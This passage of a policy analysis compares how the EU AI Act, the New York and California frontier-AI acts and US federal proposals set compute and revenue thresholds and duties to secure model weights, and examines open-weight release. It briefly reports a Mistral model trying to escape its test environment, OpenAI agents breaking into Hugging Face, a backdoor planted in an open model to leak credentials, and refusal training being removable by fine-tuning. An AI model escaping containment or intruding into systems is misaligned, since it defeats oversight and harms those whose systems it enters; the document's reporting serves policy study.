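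The New York State Senate's text counts revenue from any business, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model could meet the test through its grocery sales. It also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The revenue of a minority investor without control does not count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations. xAI had little revenue of its own in 2024, but Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which had more than $2 billion. X's revenue would probably have made xAI a large developer under the state test.

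Frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million still have to publish a transparency report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty provisions in the New York and California acts cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored these duties would face no fine under either. An attorney general might still use a general consumer protection law against it.

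### How later training counts

Both thresholds include the compute a developer uses on a model after the original training run. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example needed about 9 × 10^25 operations. If its developer uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model under the state acts. Developers now put a lot of compute into this later stage, so a company can cross a threshold months after its main training run ended.

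The EU's total is broader because Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This matters for small models trained on the output of large ones. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so generating 10 trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU threshold even if training the small model itself took little compute. The state acts don't mention synthetic data.

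Responsibility is harder to assign when one company further trains another's model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the second company as a provider in its own right if its additional training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is indicative, so the Commission could depart from it.

New York's law seems to count only a firm's own compute when determining whether it is a frontier developer, because the definition refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". The separate definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run" and later changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Read alone, it could mean that a firm making a small adjustment to a very large open-weight model must count all the compute used to train that model. A court would probably reject that reading because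 it would turn many ordinary users of open models into frontier developers.

The narrower reading creates a gap, however. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but it has no frontier developer because neither company has used 10^26 operations. In the EU the original company would be responsible for the model it trained, because 9 × 10^25 is well above the European threshold.

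### Five cases

| Developer | EU AI Act | State acts |
|---|---|---|
| A well-funded laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, $80 million revenue | Must provide adequate security | Frontier developer, but with no duty to write a framework or describe its weight security |
| A large company: 5 × 10^25 operations, revenue in the billions | Must provide adequate security | No duties |
| A firm that spends 2 × 10^25 further training someone else's open-weight model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Normally no duty; it would need to spend more than 4 × 10^25 | Probably no duties |
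| A cloud company that stores another developer's weights | No duty of its own under the act | No duties of its own |
| A developer in China: 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion revenue, model available in the EU and the three states | Must provide adequate security | Large frontier developer, so it must describe its weight security and keep to it |

The well-funded laboratory faces its largest potential fine in the EU, where the maximum for a company this small is a fixed EUR 15 million, about a fifth of its annual revenue. The laboratory could avoid the EU duty by keeping its model off the EU market. New York's act would still apply to it as a frontier developer if it developed the model in New York, even if it never released the model.

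Neither regime makes the cloud company responsible for the weights, although it physically controls them. The developer has to secure them wherever they are, which in practice means writing security terms into its contract with the cloud company. Many cloud companies also train their own models, but New York requires a framework only for "the large frontier developer's frontier models", not for a customer's. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, binds cloud providers but contains nothing specific to weights. If a cloud employee stole a model, a state attorney general would have to start by looking at what the developer had promised.

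Both laws can apply to the Chinese developer, but enforcing them would be difficult. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. But collecting a fine from a company with no American or European assets is difficult, and neither regulator could easily inspect a data centre in China. New York also forbids a large frontier developer to deploy a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and officials can at least establish a breach of that rule from New York.

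Some strong Chinese models may also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Later models have generally used more computation.

### Whether revenue is the right test

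A law that exempts developers with low revenue leaves some capable models exposed, because a well-funded laboratory can develop a capable model while earning little revenue. The harm that stolen weights can do depends on the model's capabilities, and a thief looking for a capable model will prefer the least defended one.

A thief who steals a model that can help design a weapon gets the same help whether the model's owner earned $80 million or $8 billion. Revenue affects how much business the owner loses, but negligence law and the state acts both focus on harm to others.

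Thieves won't always target the least secure developer. Criminals who want any strong model will probably go for the easiest target, and spies have done the same when several companies held the same secret, as when China took fighter aircraft designs from less secure firms on the project. But a state that wants the best model in the world can't get it from the second-best laboratory, and thieves can't easily tell how well each developer is defended. The two known leaks don't settle whether small developers are more exposed, since Mistral was nine months old when its model leaked, but LLaMA belonged to Meta, one of the richest companies in the world.

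Whether the exemption makes weights less safe depends on the duty. The state acts set no minimum standard, so an exempt laboratory only avoids having to publish its practices and follow them. It may still have excellent security, and a large developer can comply with a weak framework. Exempting the same laboratory from a minimum standard would give up much more protection.

Defenders of the revenue test can say that very few such laboratories exist. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Few companies can spend that much without substantial revenue.

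Some can, though. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. This doesn't mean it has trained a model above 10^26 operations, and a company with no product has little reason to publish the size of its training runs. The number of such companies is likely to grow. If the price of compute falls by 30% a year, the $140 million run will cost about $48 million in three years.

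Another defence is that security has fixed costs, which weigh most on small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made a similar argument about inconsistent state rules in general. The concern is reasonable, but revenue is a bad measure of what a laboratory can afford. A security programme costing $20 million a year would take a quarter of the revenue of a company with $80 million in annual revenue, but only 2% of that company's budget if investors have given it $1 billion a year to spend.

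Revenue also tends to follow capability, so a successful laboratory will eventually pass $500 million, but the delay is a problem. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a year in which press reports put its revenue below $30 million. Leaving aside the compute threshold, the state revenue test would not have classified OpenAI as large until January 2024 at the earliest. For those 17 months OpenAI probably held the most capable language model in the world, and theft of the model would have been as harmful then as later.

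The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill in Congress, would take even longer to cover a new system. The bill is about shutting down AI systems rather than protecting weights, and it would cover a system offered to others only if the system earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A new system hasn't earned anything yet, so if legislators copied this test for weight security, it would exclude every model during the months when its weights are newest and most valuable.

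There is a real case for exempting small companies, but it favors a spending test over a revenue test, because a laboratory that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for guards and encryption.

### How many developers the laws cover

Nobody outside the companies can count covered developers exactly, because most don't publish their training compute. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, but warned that the 10^25 threshold would in time cover many more. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold, though several came from the same developers.

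The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* named only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as meeting a test that combined 10^25 operations with high revenue or spending. That list looks too short, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba all have large AI research budgets and may well have trained models with more than 10^25 operations. New York should soon have better information, since large frontier developers must identify themselves to the new office and renew their statements every two years.

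Law firms have told clients to expect about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with the count nearly doubling each year. These figures appear to come from a 2025 projection by Epoch AI, which extrapolated past growth in the size of the largest training runs and in the number of models close to that size. In a separate 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP, and 103 to 306 above 10^25, by the end of 2028.

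All of these figures are counts of models, but the duties bind developers. If each developer had five models above the threshold, 200 models would mean 40 developers. The projections also assume that training runs keep growing, which depends on investors, electricity and chip supplies. But even the low end of Kumar and Manning's range would include companies well behind the leaders, which are the most likely to have revenue below $500 million. The argument that the exemption affects hardly anyone will therefore weaken over time.

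Legislators could avoid this growth by defining the frontier relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. But such a rule would stop covering older models as training runs grew, even though a model that can help build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a bigger one appears. A developer would also need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs to tell whether the law applied to it.

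The Commission can change the EU's fixed threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In the states, changes depend more on the legislatures. New York's office can use the yearly reports it must publish from 2028 to recommend changes, but it can't alter the definitions itself.

### The federal proposals

Two federal proposals would replace the states' revenue test. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that applied to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. Seven weeks later, in July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with co-sponsors including Trahan. The bill lowered the revenue figure and added a spending test.

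The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates both had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Security spending counts towards the $1 billion. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, have additional duties.

The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated privately. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill turns the ideas in the company's June policy framework into legislation. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers of models above 10^25 operations if they earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The draft bill's coverage test is not public and may differ.

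Whether a test joins the two financial conditions with "and" or "or" affects which developers the duties bind. The table applies each test to three hypothetical laboratories that have trained models using more than 10^26 operations and whose finances have been steady for three years.

| Laboratory | Large under the state acts | Large under the FRONTIER Act | Covered by Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
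| Earns $80 million a year from AI and spends $400 million | No | Yes | No |
| Earns nothing and spends $2 billion a year | No | No | Yes |
| Earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $250 million | Yes | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act would cover the laboratory with $80 million in revenue but miss a richer one with no product. Anthropic's test would cover the second but not the first. A rule that covered any developer spending $1 billion over three years, whatever its revenue, would include both. It would miss only the laboratory earning $600 million, which would be covered if the states' revenue test were kept as an alternative.

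The US House of Representatives text lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is odd because the text directs officials to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic suggests a yearly review and, eventually, a threshold based on what models can do.

### What the proposals would require for weights

Like the state acts, the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the security of "nonpublic model weights", a clearer phrase than the states' "unreleased". The bill goes further by giving a new Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements included particular security practices, developers would have to follow them, and the United States would have the minimum standard that the state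 acts lack. But the official could instead just list the subjects a framework must discuss.

The bill would also fill some of the gaps in how developers are checked. Every large developer would need a yearly audit, and the auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents. At least every six months, a licensed outside body would also have to judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer keeps its own commitments. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

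All frontier developers, including small ones, would have to report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the bill had been in force in the earlier example, where a theft was confirmed on 1 March 2027, the developer would have had to tell the federal government by 4 March.

Anthropic's framework is closer to the EU's approach, because it would require developers to maintain a security programme rather than only describe one. The programme would cover weights, the computers that train and run models, partners' access and internal processes, and would have to withstand attacks by outsiders and insiders. How strong it must be would depend on "the consequences of compromise", a standard as vague as "adequate". Developers would have to test their defences regularly, including those around algorithmic secrets, and tell the government what kinds of weakness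 they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report stolen weights within 15 days.

Much less is public about the draft bill itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that a company spokesperson told AFP the bill requires developers to "maintain a robust security program". This confirms that the draft contains a security duty, but not that it keeps every detail of the framework.

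### State law and the prospects in Congress

Both proposals would override parts of the state acts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets, so the ban would reach laws already in force despite the word "new". The FRONTIER Act would probably also override the duty to publish weight-security practices, since that duty is part of a transparency requirement. The third laboratory in the table would then lose its state duty without gaining the federal one.

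Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on the same three subjects, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which cites Politico. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts the company's June statement that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent if the draft is strong enough to count as such a law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

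Neither proposal is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. She published an outline on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast noted a week later that no bill text had followed.

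Under her version, a court might have to decide whether New York's requirement for detail makes its model-weight clause stronger than a federal clause that applies to different companies. The current bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

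## Open-weight release and the end of the duty

A developer can end its duty to guard a model's weights by publishing them, because there is no theft to prevent once anyone may download them. The EU Code ends the duty at that point, and the state acts cover only "unreleased" weights. This looks contradictory, because publication also gives the weights to the criminals and foreign states that the developer previously had to keep out.

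### Hard cases for "unreleased"

The EU Code does not define "unreleased", but under Commitment 6, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the duty lasts until the weights are "publicly available for download" or securely deleted. The state acts have no such sentence. The best clue in California's act is its separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. The drafters could have written "undeployed" if they had wanted to leave out every model that customers already use, which suggests that "unreleased" can include some of those models.

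| Case | EU Code | State acts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers use the model only online | Duty applies | Duty probably applies |
| Selected customers hold the weights under licence | Duty applies | Unclear |
| A thief posts the weights online | Duty ends for that version | Unclear |
| The developer keeps an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of a model it has published | Duty applies, unless the checkpoint is weaker than a downloadable model | Duty probably applies |
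| The developer has promised to publish the weights later | Duty applies until it does, with the same exception | Duty applies |

Licensed weights are the most important of the unclear cases, because the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 came from a customer with early access. If "unreleased" left out weights that a few customers hold, the state acts would not cover one of the few known routes for leaks. The EU Code requires a registry of every copy in every location, so a developer with such customers would need contracts requiring them to protect their copies too. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "nonpublic model weights" would also cover customers' copies.

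Whether weights are "publicly available" can be a matter of degree. NTIA describes arrangements where a developer gives weights to vetted researchers but not the general public. If the developer approves nearly everyone who fills in a form, the weights are public for most purposes, but the EU Code doesn't specify how loose the vetting must be for them to count as publicly available.

The EU Code also doesn't specify who must publish the weights for the duty to end. On a literal reading, the duty ends for a model version if a thief posts its weights on a file-sharing network, although the developer could still face a penalty for failing to protect them. The duty continues if the thief keeps the copy private, which makes sense because a second theft would put the model in more hands.

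The two systems differ most on early checkpoints. The EU Code treats each version of a model separately and exempts the weak ones. The state acts have no exemption for weak or outdated models, so an old checkpoint still counts as unreleased. A developer can reduce this burden by stating in its framework that it gives old checkpoints less protection.

### What the EU Code requires before publication

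Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may put a model on the market only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its safety measures must also suit the way it releases the model and withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Training a model to refuse to help with weapons may be adequate for an online service but not for a downloadable model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The Code lists withholding the weights at first as one safety measure.

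The decision to release a model's weights has to be right the first time, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded. Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, but none of these steps works on those copies. NTIA adds that the evidence needed to justify a restriction may appear only after release, since researchers mostly study models that are already out. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities. That margin should be wider for a downloadable model than for one offered as a service, because other people will keep improving the downloaded model for years.

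Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's security duty, but the developer still has to monitor how people use the model, for example by watching software repositories and known malware, and to report serious incidents. The AI Act relaxes some rules for freely licensed models, but not for those with systemic risk (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*).

The duty arguably ends too early to cover tampering. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia warn that someone may alter an open model before an organisation downloads it. In one experiment, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public data set and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small Alibaba model. When triggered, the model disclosed a project's login details.

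Microsoft and Nvidia recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that a file matches the one the developer published. But Commitment 6 stops applying at publication, so it doesn't require the developer to sign the file or protect the master copy that everyone downloads. Requiring both would cost very little and wouldn't restrict anyone's access.

The US AI Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption without the risk test. It required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Published weights were exempt, as published information generally is under US export law. Closed models less powerful than the strongest open model were also exempt. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but not to post them publicly. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule before it was clear whether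 any developer would publish weights to avoid the licence requirement.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral, which signed the EU Code, offered an online preview of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that the weights would follow on 27 October. They came out on 29 October, the date of Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). That was two days later than planned, but Mistral kept the promise in its launch announcement to publish them by the end of the month, as news.at notes.

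Commitment 6 covered the weights during those 23 days only if the model has systemic risk, and news.at could not establish from the company's documents whether it does. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that training took two months on about 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% of that speed, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

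This estimate may be too high. The model uses about 49 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 2 × 10^25 operations would correspond to about 70 trillion training tokens, which is unusually large, and the threshold corresponds to about 34 trillion. The model was probably close to or above the threshold, and Mistral's further training in October also counts toward it.

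If the model does have systemic risk, the promise to publish it made no difference, because the duty applies until publication. Mistral could avoid the duty only through the exemption for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a downloadable one. The scores Mistral gives for the published version show how much this comparison depends on the test.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Best other open model in Mistral's comparison | Is Mistral Large 4 inferior? |
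|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | No |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same | No |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding and fixing software flaws) | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | Yes |

Chinese open models also lead on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, according to the model card that news.at cites.

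Whether the model was exempt may also have changed during October. The preview scored 28% on Terminal-Bench, well behind GLM-5.3. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 41%, just ahead of GLM-5.3. On Terminal-Bench alone, the model was exempt when the preview opened but no longer exempt by the time Mistral published it. A developer that relied on the exemption would have to repeat the comparison during training and be ready to add protection quickly.

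The EU Code doesn't explain how to compare models to decide whether one is "inferior". It has a much more precise test for deciding whether a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one and so needs less evaluation. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on any relevant benchmark of general or dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must justify the claim in its Model Report. The Code doesn't apply either requirement to the word "inferior".

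The developer therefore decides at first whether its own model is inferior, and the AI Office can challenge that decision later. Signatories have agreed to interpret the text in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which suggests comparing the capabilities that would make a theft dangerous. On that reading, Mistral would have needed evidence about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, not just a lower score on a single cyber index. The model used for comparison must also be one with systemic risk, because the glossary defines "model" that way. If DeepSeek trained its model with little enough compute to stay below the threshold, Mistral might not have been able to use it for comparison.

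A developer's publicity can count against it, too. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told journalists at the preview's launch that the model was "above the Chinese models on certain aspects, including cyber". Mistral would have found it awkward to tell the AI Office in the same month that the model was inferior to them.

Protecting the weights was the safer course, even though a thief who stole them in mid-October would have gained only about two weeks' use of a weaker version of a model that was about to be free. ITPro also reports that publication was to wait until security tests were complete, and a theft would have released the model whatever the tests found. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that security experts and public authorities were meanwhile testing a version with fewer safety restrictions.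 Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, said that the model had tried to get out of its test environment and that the company had prevented it.

The duty may continue for some versions. news.at reports that selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense, have access to a specialised variant. Publishing the main model doesn't make this variant public, so Mistral would still have to protect it unless it is weaker than some downloadable model. Mistral probably no longer has to protect the October preview, because the version it published appears to be better in every respect that matters.

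The state acts probably never applied, because the model seems to have used much less than 10^26 operations.

### How long the protection lasts

The length of the EU duty depends on the progress of open models, because the developer of a closed model that is the first to reach some level of ability has to protect it only until a downloadable model does better. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months overall. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the lag of the best Chinese open models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. On those figures, the duty to protect such a closed model lasts roughly half a year after its launch.

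Weights need protection for longer than the lag if the lag is measured between public launches. A developer that uses a model internally for three months before selling it must protect it during those months too, which brings the total for cyber abilities to seven to ten months. The averages may also hide large differences between abilities. An open model could catch up in coding but remain far behind in biology, and the closed model's weights would then still be worth guarding.

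A developer needs good security for as long as it stays ahead of open models, even though each of its models needs protection only for a short time. RAND estimated that its most urgent measures would take about a year, so a company that started on them when it finished a model would complete them after the duty to protect that model had lapsed. Leading developers also replace their models often. If a company launches a better model every two months and open models are six months behind, it will have about three models to protect at any time.

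The exemption can remove the duty entirely for companies that are not ahead, and a competitor's decision can trigger it. If DeepSeek publishes a model stronger than any a European company has, that company no longer has to follow Commitment 6, even though DeepSeek never signed the EU Code. A leak might have the same effect, because the exemption doesn't depend on whether the developer agreed to the download. If a thief posted the strongest closed model in the world, nearly every other signatory could claim the exemption immediately.

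A criminal who can download a strong model gains little by stealing a weaker one, so expensive protection for the weaker model would be wasted. NTIA used similar reasoning when it assessed open models by their "marginal" risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and other technologies already create. But it warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to release another. The same caution applies to security, because a weaker model might still be better at one dangerous task or easier to run on cheap hardware, and a single overall score would not show either.

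The exemption releases a signatory only from Commitment 6. Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent exemption, so a company with an outdated model must still provide "adequate" cybersecurity, though very little may be adequate for such a model. The AI Office could make the rule much more predictable by publishing a list of downloadable models that developers may use for comparison, including which abilities each model can be used to compare.

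### The charge of inconsistency

The argument that these laws contradict themselves has four steps:

1. The law makes developers guard their weights because outsiders could use them to do great harm.
2. Publication gives the weights to all those outsiders at once.
3. If the possible harm is serious enough to require protection against theft, it is serious enough to forbid publication.
4. The law allows publication.

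It follows that legislators should either restrict publication or stop requiring security.

The fourth step is the weakest in the EU's case, because the EU allows a signatory to publish a model only after it has found the risk acceptable. If the theft of a model would be too dangerous, publishing it normally would be too, so the rules on protecting weights and on publishing them are consistent.

The third step also leaves out what happens between training and release. Suppose that one new model in ten would be dangerous to publish, and that testing catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Someone who steals an untested model has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous one, but only about 2% of the models that pass the tests are dangerous. Security before release therefore reduces the risk even if the developer intends to publish every model that passes. It also gives the developer time to warn software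 companies about flaws the model can exploit, so they can fix them before the release.

This defence depends on the quality of the tests. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), the company also warns that the safeguards on its own service don't apply when people host the model themselves. The refusals trained into the weights remain, but people can try to remove them, so a useful test before publication has to measure what the model can do after such an attempt.

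The state acts are harder to defend in this way. They require a large developer to describe how it reviews risks before deployment, but they don't forbid it from publishing a model it considers dangerous. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislatures dropped that prohibition but kept a clause on weight security, which left the developer to decide whether to release the weights. Protecting the developer's choice still has some value, since a company that tests carefully will choose better than a thief.

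Another reply is that a thief gains a secret advantage, while publication helps everyone. This is a good reason for a government to worry about a rival state stealing a model. Publication also lets defenders use the same tools as attackers. According to the Manhattan Institute, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own servers. But the state acts are about catastrophic harm, and the reply is weak there because publication gives a model to far more criminals who might misuse it than a single theft would.

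The benefits of openness are a better answer. Companies can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their own language or field, and keep using it whatever its developer later decides. Theft provides almost none of this to the public. These benefits can justify some extra risk, but not unlimited risk. A model that gave thousands of people real help in making a biological weapon would be bad to publish even if it were also very useful for translation.

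The charge of inconsistency therefore fails against the EU Code, provided the AI Office enforces the acceptable-risk test, but it partly succeeds against the state acts. The obvious way to make the acts consistent would be to restore the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Dropping the security duty would also make them consistent, but it would leave untested models exposed to theft.

### Publication as a way out of security costs

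Because publication ends the duty, a developer could in theory publish a model to save money on security, but a company that keeps training new models would save little. If it spends $20 million a year on guarded servers and a security team, it will still need most of them for the next model. Only a developer that trained a single model and then stopped would save the whole amount.

Publishing a model also lets other companies host it and compete with its developer, which lowers what the developer can charge. Mistral's licence limits this loss by requiring a separate commercial agreement from anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others, according to news.at. The Manhattan Institute says that leading American developers keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Many of those models are probably weak enough to be exempt from Commitment 6 already.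 Commercial considerations seem to matter much more to these companies than the cost of legal compliance.

The duty could also discourage release slightly, because a laboratory that always meant to publish must still protect its model during training if the model is ahead of the open ones. It may see little point in guarding something it plans to give away. Few such laboratories will abandon a release over this, since the duty applies equally to a model they keep closed. They are more likely to publish sooner and cut testing short. The EU Code's risk test limits that temptation, but the state acts do little about it.

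Ending the duty at publication creates the worst incentive for a developer that finds serious holes in its security, because publishing the weights would end a continuing breach of the duty and make any later theft irrelevant. In the EU, the developer would first have to show that publication was acceptably safe, and it would remain liable for the earlier breach. Under the state acts, it could publish as long as it followed its own framework and described the risks honestly. No developer appears to have done this, and companies have good reason not to give away their most valuable property. But the possibility is another argument for combining the security duty with a test of whether the release is safe.

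### Export controls, free speech and safe harbours

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

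The government could never have done this to published weights, because nobody can switch off the copies. Khawam argues that developers lose control at publication and that export controls still work only if applied at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is publication, followed by the chips and data centres needed to run a very large model. American controls on publication would not affect foreign releases. Even if American companies published nothing, DeepSeek and Mistral could still raise the level of the best downloadable model, which would reduce the number of models that the EU Code protects.

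The June episode also made open weights more attractive. Stock told Journal du Net that nobody could ever cut off access to Mistral's model, because weights that people have copied all over the internet are much harder to withdraw. Customers who remember June will see that as a benefit, but it also makes a mistaken release hard to correct.

A US law that required permission to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The nearest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an encryption software case in which a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can understand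 them by reading the numbers. But researchers do learn from studying them, and the court protected source code even though it accepted that most people can't read it.

If weights are speech, a licensing system would need safeguards like those the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Officials would have to decide quickly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and a court would have to review it promptly. A deadline of a few weeks might work for a model the developer has been testing for months, but it would be much too short if the government started its own evaluation from scratch.

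A duty to guard unreleased weights against theft avoids most of this difficulty because it leaves the developer free to publish. That gives American legislators a practical reason to regulate security before they regulate release, even if the result looks inconsistent.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain that would avoid compulsory licensing. AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In return for this protection, they would agree to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent evaluation. The Institute, which favours competition with China over restrictions, notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

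The evaluation would give the United States a pre-release test similar to the EU's, but only for companies that took the bargain. The schedule is the risky part, because a company that had promised a model by June would press the evaluators to approve it by then, and they would need enough independence to refuse. The Institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and of little use to competitors trying to copy the company's best work. It believes such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

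Regular American releases would also affect the security duty in Europe. Each release that outperformed the existing open models would exempt more closed models from Commitment 6, on a date known in advance. A European developer could then plan its security around the American release schedule, a possibility the drafters of the EU Code probably did not anticipate.
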